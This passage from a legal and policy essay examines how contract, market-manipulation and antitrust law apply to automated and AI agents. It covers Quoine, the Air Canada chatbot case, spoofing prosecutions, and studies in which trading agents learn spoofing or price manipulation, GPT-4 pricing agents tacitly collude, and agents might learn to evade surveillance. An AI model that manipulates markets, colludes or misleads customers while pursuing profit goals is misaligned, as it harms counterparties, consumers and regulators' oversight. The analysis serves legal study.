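Four of the five judges considered Boonen's state of mind. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input and could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The four judges therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that.

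Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that this required a programmer to predict future mistakes. The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that a programmer need only have a type of mistake in mind, not the particular one that later occurs. It also extended the period in which knowledge counts, so that it runs from programming until the contract is made. Someone who learns of a mistake during that period and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having been innocent when the code was written.

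On the evidence, Boonen had neither kind of knowledge. He had twice lowered the fallback price, first to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10, and had chosen it mainly to keep the software working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how they might happen. His email showed only what he knew afterwards. Quoine lost on the contract claim but won on the separate question of whether it had held the Bitcoin on trust.

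The majority also rejected the defence because both programs had worked as designed, so the customers were mistaken about whether the platform would fail, not about a term of the contract. The judges accepted that this point might have been enough to defeat the common-law defence, and assumed there had been a relevant mistake when they considered Boonen's knowledge. A later court that disliked the programmer rule could therefore give it less weight.

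### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but would have let Quoine undo the trades under the court's more flexible equitable powers. He thought the majority's test left out the state of the market when the deal was made, which is usually what matters most in a case of mistake. Boonen could fail that test only by foreseeing the particular accident, which was impossible, or by believing that every trade at his fallback price would have to be a mistake. Mance would instead have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what had happened that night. The only possible answer was the one Boonen had given in his email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

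The majority found this sort of hypothetical artificial. The traders had chosen a system in which no one would see a deal before it was made, and they had not bargained for a right to review it afterwards. Certainty also has practical value here, because B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would have protected outsiders who bought in good faith, and noted that nobody had argued these resales prevented a reversal.

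Mance's test seems better suited to a windfall of this kind. Under the majority's test, a programmer is better off giving little thought to how an extreme price might be accepted, and B2C2's case would have been weaker if Boonen had considered it more carefully. But Mance's test is useful mainly for undoing bargains. Under it, a court asks what someone would have known if they had been watching, and it could not fairly convict a person of fraud on that basis.

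### An agent that works out its own price

The majority treated "deterministic" as meaning both that a program gives the same output for the same input and that it does only what its programmer laid down. A language model can meet the first condition without meeting the second, because an engineer can set it up to give the same answer to the same prompt every time even though nobody has programmed that answer. The case for looking to the programmer's knowledge depends on someone having laid down the response, as Boonen did when he chose the number. That case is weak for any agent that works out its own prices, even if it always gives the same output for the same input.

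Suppose a wholesaler tells an AI agent to buy copper wire as cheaply as possible. A seller's clerk accidentally lists the price of a metre as the price of a reel. The agent compares the listing with market prices, writes in its log that this is probably an error, and orders 500 reels. The developer trained the model months earlier for thousands of customers and wasn't thinking about wire, and the employee who wrote the instruction wasn't thinking about pricing errors. If the court considers only what these people knew, it will find that the wholesaler didn't know about the error, and the wholesaler will keep the wire. If a human buyer had noticed the error, the law would have attributed that knowledge to the wholesaler and the seller could have escaped the sale, so the wholesaler benefits from having replaced its buyer with software.

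The majority's rule would still work in some cases. If the employee had told the agent to look for mispriced listings, that would be an instruction to exploit a type of mistake. If staff had watched the agent do this before and left it running for the profit, their knowledge would count too. The rule is hard to apply the first time it happens, and every later time if nobody reads the logs.

The trial judge in *Quoine* had allowed for a different approach. He expected the law on knowledge to develop as disputes arose, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own", in a passage that Mance quoted in the Singapore Court of Appeal. Mance's test would already help the wire seller, because any reasonable trader would have spotted the error, and a court would not have to decide whether the agent had understood it.

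### The UN's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislatures the following year (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and the guide describes all of them as tools with no will of their own.

Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute what a system does. If they haven't, its action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known what the system was doing, and cannot disown an action just because it was unexpected. The wire order is therefore attributed to the wholesaler. Under article 10, using an automated system does not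 in itself excuse breaking a legal rule.

None of this establishes what the wholesaler knew. The drafters considered a separate rule on state of mind, and one suggestion was to look to the system's design and the circumstances of its deployment. That is close to the *Quoine* majority's approach, with more attention to the deployer. The drafters left the rule out because legal requirements about knowledge and intention vary so much, and judges will have to identify the relevant factors case by case.

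Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, deals with some of the same cases by another route. It stops one party from relying on an action of the other party's system if two conditions are met:

1. the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action;
2. the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the action was unexpected.

If the wire seller's own AI agent had misquoted the price, the seller could rely on this article, and it would be enough that the wholesaler ought to have realised the price was wrong. The article would not apply to the human clerk's mistake, because it covers only what automated systems do.

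It is less clear that article 8 would have changed the result in *Quoine*. The guide's test is what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. If B2C2's situation was that everyone had gone home and the software was trading alone, a reasonable person would have known nothing. If the court instead imagines somebody watching the trades, the article leads to Mance's result. B2C2 could also have argued that the "irreversible" clause was an agreement to the contrary, which article 8 allows.

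The model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote, recommends that countries consider the model law. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this model law and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

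The bereavement-fare claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, did not depend on what anyone knew. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within days, but Air Canada refused.

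To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, and that relying on it was reasonable and had caused a loss. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity "a remarkable submission". He saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the airline's site against another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

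To hold Air Canada liable, Rivers had to find that it had been careless, but he wrote very little about this. Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, so he had no evidence of testing or monitoring to consider. A company that could show careful testing might have a better defense against such a claim. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It made Air Canada pay for a misleading statement, without deciding that the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket.

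Air Canada's knowledge would have mattered more if the chatbot had misled another customer in the same way. In February 2023, one of the airline's representatives admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If the airline had then left the answer unchanged, the next customer could have argued that it knew the answer was false.

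## How have prosecutors and regulators proved the intent behind trading algorithms?

The majority in *Quoine* looked at what the person who wrote the program knew. American prosecutors have taken a similar approach in market manipulation cases, sometimes with strong evidence, because traders had told their programmers or colleagues what they were doing. An AI agent that learns its own strategy could manipulate a market without being told to.

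Most of the criminal cases concern spoofing, which US law defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Suppose corn futures (contracts to buy or sell corn at a set price on a future date) cost $3.05 a bushel and a trader wants to buy at $3.00. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00, then several large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like a rush to sell and lower their prices until one sells to the trader at $3.00. The trader then cancels the large orders.

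Cancelling an order is normally legal, and high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, cancel the vast majority of theirs. Whether the large orders are criminal depends on what the trader intended when placing them.

### A program built to avoid trading

In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, had a programmer called Jeremiah Park write two programs for him. In one cycle lasting about two-thirds of a second, they used large orders to push the price of copper up, sold five contracts, then used large orders to push the price down and bought the contracts back slightly cheaper. Over some ten weeks, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made Coscia $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the convictions in *USA v. Michael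 Coscia* (2017).

Park testified that the programs cancelled the large orders in three situations:

1. a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds;
2. another trader had filled part of a large order;
3. other traders had completely filled the small order.

The time limit is weak evidence of intent, since honest traders also withdraw old prices before the market moves. Cancelling after a partial fill is much stronger evidence. Someone who wants to sell fifty contracts is normally pleased when a buyer takes the first five, but Coscia's program cancelled the rest when that happened. It also cancelled the large orders as soon as the small order was filled, which suggests that their purpose was to help fill the small one.

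These rules show how the program worked, but a defendant could still say that they were the programmer's idea or a clumsy way of limiting risk. Coscia gave a similar explanation when asked in a deposition why only the large orders had such protection, replying, "That's just how it was programmed." Park's testimony made that hard to believe and connected the design to Coscia's own purpose. Park said Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market.

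The trading records showed that the programs had done what Coscia asked. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of his small orders and only 0.08% of his large ones. An exchange official testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders. This comparison undercuts the explanation that he was just trading as other high-frequency traders do.

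Ripple accepted that no single item necessarily proved spoofing, but thought the items together easily supported the verdict. He also distinguished spoofing from legal orders that depend on later events. A stop-loss order, for example, tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. The trader wants that order to go through if the price falls that far, whereas Coscia meant from the start to cancel his large orders.

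### The same inference without a program

Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, precious-metals traders at JPMorgan, entered their orders by hand, so there was no code to examine. The same appeals court upheld their convictions in *United States v. Gregg Smith* (Kirsch, 2025). A finance expert who studied 100 trading episodes found that Smith's suspected spoof orders had a fill rate of 0.18%, against 79.11% for the orders he apparently wanted to trade. Nowak's rates were 0.22% and 90.11%.

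Three former colleagues who admitted spoofing testified that they had seen the defendants do it too. One said Smith had explained that "size moves the market" and had complained when somebody traded against his spoof orders. Another said Nowak had coached him before a compliance review to say they had intended to trade every order. Even so, the jurors reported a deadlock after a week and convicted only after the judge told them to keep deliberating. They acquitted both men of conspiracy.

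Smith and Nowak argued that their intent was conditional because they had planned to cancel only if their genuine orders were filled. Kirsch replied that courts measure intent when a trader places the order. A trader who is willing to trade under certain conditions doesn't intend to cancel at that moment, but the jury could find that these two never wanted the spoof orders to trade. Waiting for the genuine order to be filled before cancelling is part of how spoofing works. Kirsch also confirmed that prosecutors can prove intent from circumstantial evidence, and that jurors may reject an innocent explanation that fits the same facts. A third trader, Christopher Jordan, admitted spoofing but had told the FBI he did not think it was wrong, a belief that was no defence to wire fraud.

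The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, brought a parallel civil case against Smith and Nowak, which ended in consent judgments in December 2025. Smith agreed to pay $200,000, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

Juries do not always accept statistical evidence of intent. In 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former UBS trader, after his lawyer attacked the case as "prosecution by statistics", as Law360's *Ex-UBS Trader Acquitted Of Spoofing Scheme* reports. But the charge was conspiracy, so the jurors may have doubted that Flotron had conspired with anyone, regardless of what they thought of the statistics.

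### When the orders are real

In 2014 the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, found that Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, had manipulated the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq-listed stocks over six months. It was the agency's first manipulation case against a high-frequency firm. Fill rates would have been useless as evidence of intent because Athena actually traded.

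Before the close, Nasdaq announced which stocks had too many buyers or sellers at the closing price. The law firm White & Case explains that Athena placed orders to supply the missing shares or buyers at the close, then used an algorithm called Gravy to build up the opposite position before the close came. If there were too many buyers, for example, Athena would offer to sell them shares at the closing price and buy those shares in the open market, mostly in the last seconds. This buying pushed up the price Athena would receive. According to CFO, Athena accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks in the final seconds.

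Buying a lot of shares quickly pushes the price up, so an impatient but honest firm might leave a similar trading record. The SEC therefore relied heavily on internal e-mails. In a passage of the order quoted by Themis Trading, a brokerage, a manager described the buying pattern the firm wanted as having "a crescendo at the end". In other messages, the results were called "owning the game". The messages show that managers had planned the late burst of trading and understood its effect on prices.

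Knowing that a trade will move the price is different from trading in order to move it, and a court might have had to decide which of the two the e-mails proved. Fox Business' *High-Speed Trading Firm Settles with SEC on Manipulation Charges* reports that Athena paid $1 million to settle without admitting or denying the charges, so no court decided the question.

### The programmer who built someone else's tool

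Jitesh Thakkar's software company wrote a program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it for spoofing. One function kept Sarao's large orders last in the queue, where other traders were least likely to fill them before he cancelled them. Sarao paid $24,200 for the software and used it to make over $1 million on spoofed trades, according to LexBlog. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing.

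The function looks a lot like Coscia's cancellation rules, since it also helped large orders avoid trading. But Coscia commissioned his programs and profited from them, whereas Thakkar built a tool for a customer. Thakkar's defence was that he had never met Sarao in person, had heard only that Sarao wanted his orders at the back of the queue, and received no share of the profits. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy during the trial for lack of evidence of an agreement. The jury then split 10–2 in his favour on the remaining counts, and prosecutors dropped the case in April 2019, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Prosecutors had not charged Park, whose testimony helped convict his client, Coscia.

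The CFTC also agreed to drop its civil claims against Thakkar personally (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). His company accepted an injunction and paid $72,600, three times its fee.

The developer of a general-purpose AI model is further removed from any trade than Thakkar, who knew that his client wanted an order to stay at the back of the queue. The developer may not even know that a customer trades futures, so a prosecutor would probably need evidence that the developer had been warned about that customer or had marketed the model for manipulation.

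### How a trading agent can learn to manipulate

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn to spoof without anyone describing spoofing to it. In this kind of training, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that scored well. If the score is trading profit, money made by distorting the price counts as much as money made by predicting it. Suppose the agent happens to place a large sell order, buys cheaply and then cancels the sell order. If that is profitable, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

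*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) summarises an experiment in a simulated stock market in which a reinforcement-learning trader with the simple goal of making a profit discovered spoofing, so long as it could place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a generative model learned to produce spoofing orders that looked like legitimate market-making. Fill rates might be of little use as evidence against such a trader.

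Manipulation doesn't require cancelled orders. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated a market in which every trade moves the price permanently, but a trade ten times as large moves it only about 26% further. A simpler hypothetical market shows how someone could exploit this. In it, any purchase raises the price by one cent and any sale lowers it by one cent, whatever the size. An agent buys 100 shares ten times, paying $10.00 a share for the first lot and $10.09 for the last. The price is now $10.10, and the agent sells all 1,000 shares at once. It paid $10.045 a share on average, so it makes $55, less any discount it has to give for selling so many shares together.

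The agent in the experiment had 21 trading steps and had to start and finish with no holdings. It was not given the equations that determined prices. The experiment compared it with a conventional method that had the correct equations but had to estimate the size of the price effects from the same amount of data. When prices were moderately volatile, the agent found profitable manipulation and did better than the conventional method. The conventional method did better when volatility was low, because its estimates were then very accurate. When volatility was high, neither found any profitable manipulation, presumably because random price movements hid the effects of their own trades.

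The experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues shows that an agent can find manipulation without being given a description of it, which earlier work had not always tested. They point out that a 2016 study gave its agent a menu of honest and manipulative actions and let it learn when each was profitable. But the agent in their own experiment had no honest way to make money. It had no information about where prices were heading, so it could only manipulate, lose money or do nothing. The experiment therefore does not show how often an agent would manipulate if it could also earn money honestly.

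Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a trader who also profits from movements in a benchmark, a published price that other contracts depend on. The manipulator did worse on its market trades but gained significantly more from the benchmark. A court could use this pattern as evidence of intent even without e-mails, because a trader who repeatedly accepts losses in one place needs some explanation for them. With a learning agent, the explanation may just be that the firm included the benchmark contract in the agent's score.

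### Algorithms that learn to cooperate

Several agents can also learn to manipulate or restrain competition together. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading algorithms sustained collusive profits "without agreement, communication, or intent". Goldstein describes the experiments in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank.

The simulated market had traders who bought and sold at random, a market-maker, long-term investors and speculators with information about an asset's value. Algorithms played the speculators. Each kept a table of estimated profits for every action in every situation and updated it after each trade. Speculators who all trade aggressively on their information compete away most of the profit, so they all earn more if they hold back, as a cartel would. The researchers compared the algorithms' profits with what speculators would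 earn by competing and by acting as a cartel.

The algorithms earned collusive profits when the level of random trading was low or high, but not in between. At low levels, they had learned that an aggressive trade could push the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others, so they avoided such trades. At high levels there was no such threat, but the algorithms had stopped using aggressive strategies after some bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

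That difference should matter to a regulator who wants to punish collusion. An algorithm that holds back because it has learned to expect retaliation behaves rather like a cartel member, whereas one that holds back after a few unlucky trades has made a mistake that happens to benefit its competitors. A regulator can't tell the two apart from profits alone. In both cases, prices reflect less information and the market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price.

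In a follow-up study, the researchers used algorithms that could plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, the algorithms bought until the price was well above that value, then sold while other traders were still following the trend. Goldstein reports these results with charts rather than numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Goldstein argues that the results are credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, do not know whether they are in an experiment. But the simulated market could still differ from a real one, where competitors enter, firms replace their algorithms and many kinds of software trade at once. The experiments are good evidence that collusion can arise without human intent, but much weaker evidence of how common it is.

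### What would be left of the case against Coscia?

Suppose a fund gives a learning agent the goal of maximising profit, and the agent begins to trade exactly as Coscia's programs did. The fill rates would be the same. Investigators might not find a written cancellation rule, but they could run a copy of the agent in a simulator and see whether it withdraws large orders as soon as someone starts to fill them. This would be good evidence of what the orders do. But no programmer could testify about a decoy, and no employee would have intended to cancel anything. Respondeat superior would then give a prosecutor nothing to attribute to the fund. (Whether the agent's behaviour could itself count as intent is a separate dispute.)

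The case for intent becomes stronger if a manager discovers the pattern and leaves the agent running. Courts measure intent when an order is placed, so for each later order they would consider the manager's knowledge that nearly all the large orders will be cancelled. The courts in *Coscia* and *Smith* looked for a purpose of moving the market, which is different from knowledge. But a jury could infer that purpose fairly easily if the manager understood why the cancelled orders were profitable and let the agent keep placing them for that reason.

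### Europe: liability for the effect

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, regulators can fine a firm for market manipulation without proving that anyone intended it. Article 12 says a firm manipulates the market if its orders or trades give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if they secure an abnormal or artificial price. The article expressly covers algorithmic trading, and an annex lists warning signs, including orders that change the best available price and are withdrawn before execution. For companies, national law must allow maximum fines of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover. EU countries must also make serious manipulation a crime, but only when someone commits it intentionally. The UK has kept its own version of the regulation since leaving the EU.

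Under this approach, the fund would be liable once its agent's orders misled the market, unless it proved that it had legitimate reasons and was following a practice the regulator had accepted. Regulators have accepted very few such practices.

Intent still has some role, though. A large sell order signals that somebody is willing to sell. When a person spoofs, that signal is false because the person does not want to sell. If an agent has no wishes that a court will recognise, the regulator needs another reason to call the signal false. The best one is probably that the agent reliably withdraws the order when a buyer appears, so other traders see a willingness to sell that doesn't exist.

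American law also has rules that don't require proof of intent. The CFTC's general anti-fraud rule covers reckless as well as intentional manipulation. The statute that prohibits spoofing also forbids "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading while a futures market is closing. And the CFTC can punish a registered firm for failing to supervise its trading diligently, without proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market. The CFTC would have a better chance against the fund under these rules than with a spoofing charge, if someone had ignored a risk or neglected to supervise.

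### Testing before trading

EU rules require firms to test trading algorithms before using or substantially changing them, in an environment separate from the live market. Someone designated by senior management must approve the launch. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and run automated surveillance for manipulation. The UK inherited these rules. In the United States, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body requires people who design or significantly modify stock-trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which brings them under its supervision rules. The CFTC proposed detailed controls for algorithmic futures trading in 2015, but in 2020 it withdrew the proposal and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

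These duties create records that can later be evidence of what the firm knew. A manager who saw the agent spoof in a test and approved it anyway would have trouble denying recklessness. But firms often test strategies by replaying past prices, which do not react to the agent's orders, so spoofing earns nothing in the test. An agent could pass and then start manipulating if it kept learning in the live market. To test for manipulation, a firm needs a simulator in which other traders respond to the agent's orders, and the results would be only as reliable as the simulation of those traders.

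In February 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents directed to maximise profits might converge on coordinated manipulation. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that trading models might learn to make market stress more likely because they profit from it, and might collude without their managers intending or knowing it. Neither warning changed the standard of liability, but both make it harder for a large trading firm to claim that it did not know of these risks.

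### Recklessness or effects?

One possible reform would make a firm liable for manipulation if it recklessly deployed an agent. A court would then consider what people at the firm knew about the risk, without having to consider the agent's own intentions. But every firm that follows the research now knows there is some risk. If that knowledge alone made using reinforcement learning reckless, the rule would amount to a ban. Courts would instead have to decide whether the firm's testing and monitoring were good enough, so the reform would depend on regulators saying what good testing involves.

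The alternative is to judge the agent's effects, as Europe's administrative rules largely do. Goldstein argues that regulators may need to stop requiring evidence of communication or intent when algorithms collude. An effects-based rule would apply to the fund even if its staff had been careful and noticed nothing.

The objection is that legitimate trading has many of the same effects as manipulation. A pension fund that sells a large holding lowers the price, and a market-maker cancels constantly because prices keep changing. According to figures from Coscia's trial, 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders stayed open for more than a second. A crude rule against cancelling large orders within a second could therefore catch roughly a third of these traders' large orders. Firms might respond by placing fewer orders, which would make it harder for everyone else to trade.

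A rule that combined several signs would be much more accurate. Coscia's orders came in two sizes with very different fill rates, the large ones were canceled when anyone traded against them, and they repeatedly helped the small ones get filled. Few honest strategies would fit this whole pattern. But if firms train agents to avoid triggering surveillance, the agents may learn forms of manipulation that it doesn't measure, so regulators would have to keep the rule broad enough to cover new patterns.

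That breadth is acceptable for an order to stop trading or return profits, but it is harder to defend when the penalty is prison. Coscia argued that the spoofing statute was too vague and invited arbitrary enforcement. Ripple rejected this argument partly because prosecutors must prove intent, which limits whom they can charge. If Congress removed the intent requirement from the crime, the court would lose one of its reasons for upholding the statute. An effects-based rule is therefore better suited to civil enforcement, with criminal penalties reserved for people who knew what their agent was doing or consciously ignored the risk.

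## Can pricing agents break competition law if no person agreed to fix prices?

A trader with the required intent can commit spoofing alone, but a cartel needs at least two members. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but not high prices in themselves. If AI agents keep prices high and nobody at the competing firms has made an agreement, there may be no offence.

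### Agreement as a shared state of mind

Competitors can agree without writing anything down or even speaking, but US courts look for a meeting of minds. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for $30, and each owner privately expects the other to hold that price. Those expectations alone are not an agreement. The owners have an agreement, and are committing a crime, if each has also let the other know that they will hold the price as long as the other does.

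US courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal per se, so they do not examine its effects or the parties' motives. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, said that prosecutors must show the conduct was intentional but not that the defendant knew it was a crime.

Parallel pricing alone is usually lawful because sellers cannot reasonably be expected to ignore their competitors' prices. A petrol station owner, for example, can see the sign across the road. Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that no court could sensibly order such an owner to set prices as if the competitor did not exist. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement,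 and that parallel conduct alone is not enough.

### From a price-fixing program to a shared vendor

David Topkins and other poster sellers on Amazon Marketplace agreed in 2013 to align their prices. Topkins wrote code that made his pricing software follow the agreement. He pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. Using software did not excuse him, because he and the other sellers had made the agreement themselves.

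The evidence of agreement is less direct in the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The federal government sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave RealPage non-public data, which it used to recommend rents to their competitors. Lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spokes, with the vendor as the hub and its contract with each landlord as a spoke. Glad said that such cases depend on whether there is a "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves. If there is, the per se rule applies and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Otherwise, a court weighs the effects of the vendor's contracts under the more lenient rule of reason.

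No court has decided whether the landlords who used RealPage had such an agreement. RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting anything. Under the settlement, it can use only rental data at least twelve months old, cannot report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

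In the renters' case, a federal court has approved a settlement of nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. Other cases continue. A group of states argues that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage does not end their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In Washington, D.C., a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's lawsuit (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

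European law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same online booking system. The system's administrator sent them a message saying it would cap online discounts at 3%, and then applied the cap. The judges held that if an agency knew about the message, a court could presume it had taken part unless the agency objected publicly, reported the matter to the authorities or showed other evidence against the presumption, such as regularly giving bigger discounts.

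A court could infer that an agency knew about the message if there was other evidence besides the sending, but it had to let the agency show that it had never read the message. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to unread pension documents in *Sulyma*. An agency whose AI agent handled its inbox might argue that no person had read the message. That defence would be weak in Europe, because the European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control.

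The plaintiffs in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) had the weakest evidence of agreement. They had stayed at Las Vegas Strip hotels that all licensed pricing software from Cendyn. The hotels adopted the software at different times over about a decade and could reject its recommendations, although Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90% of them. The plaintiffs did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. They also dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, and argued instead that the separate licences had together raised prices.

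The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case. Judge Carlos Bea wrote that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed to follow a third party's recommendations. But it was not enough to show a violation that several competitors bought the same software and prices then rose. The American Antitrust Institute criticised the requirement to show that the licences themselves restrained competition in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*. The case ended in April 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

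Three months later, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar lawsuit about Atlantic City hotels that used software from the same company. Its ruling in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* was the first by an appeals court to directly address what plaintiffs must allege in a complaint about an algorithmic hub-and-spoke conspiracy, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the judges read the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's non-public data along with its competitors', which the plaintiffs can now try to prove.

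The two rulings are easier to reconcile than lawyers have suggested by calling them a split. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped the claim that the Atlantic City plaintiffs won on, and only the Atlantic City complaint, as the judges read it, alleged pooled data. A decision to give a vendor confidential data is hard to explain as independent if the person making it knows that competitors do the same and that the vendor will use the data to advise them all.

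Glad applies the same reasoning to language models. In his view, "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". If firms fed a model confidential data and knew that competitors would receive prices based on it, the model could be the hub. He stresses that this is not a charging theory. The model would also be a hub in this sense only if it used one customer's data to answer another.

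### How prices stay high without messages

Competitors that share no vendor and never communicate can still keep prices high. Suppose two petrol stations each charge a high price and earn $1,000 a day. If the first cuts its price, it earns $1,600 that day. The second responds the next day, and from then on both charge a low price and earn $600 a day each. Compared with keeping its price high, the first station gains $600 on the first day but loses $400 on every later day.

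Whether an owner gains by cutting the price depends on how much they value future profit. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of tomorrow's profit. Keeping the high price forever is worth 1,000/(1 − δ), while cutting it is worth 1,600 + 600δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as profitable if δ is 0.6 or more, so an owner who values tomorrow's dollar at 60 cents or more has no reason to cut, even though neither owner has promised anything. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes makes high prices easier to sustain, because a price cut wins extra customers for less time.

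*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models price in this way. Two agents running on GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. In each round they set prices at the same time, then each saw both prices and its own sales and profit. They could not message each other, but each wrote notes for its own next round. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the competitor was a program. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, which each seller would choose if it considered only the current round, was 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.92.

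The researchers ran the game 21 times with each of two prompts. One told the agents not to take actions that undermined profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the prompt about lower prices, the average over the last 50 rounds was 1.69. The profitability prompt led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt without thinking about competition law. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72.

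The agents' notes suggest one reason. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 attempts, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by almost the same amount. The change is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so notes about avoiding price wars are probably only part of the explanation.

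### How robust is the effect?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed challenge in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They ran similar experiments with an open-source model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and varied how alike the competitors were. In the table, "patient" agents were instructed to value future profit, and "short-sighted" ones considered only the current round.

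| Competing agents | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see the other's past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

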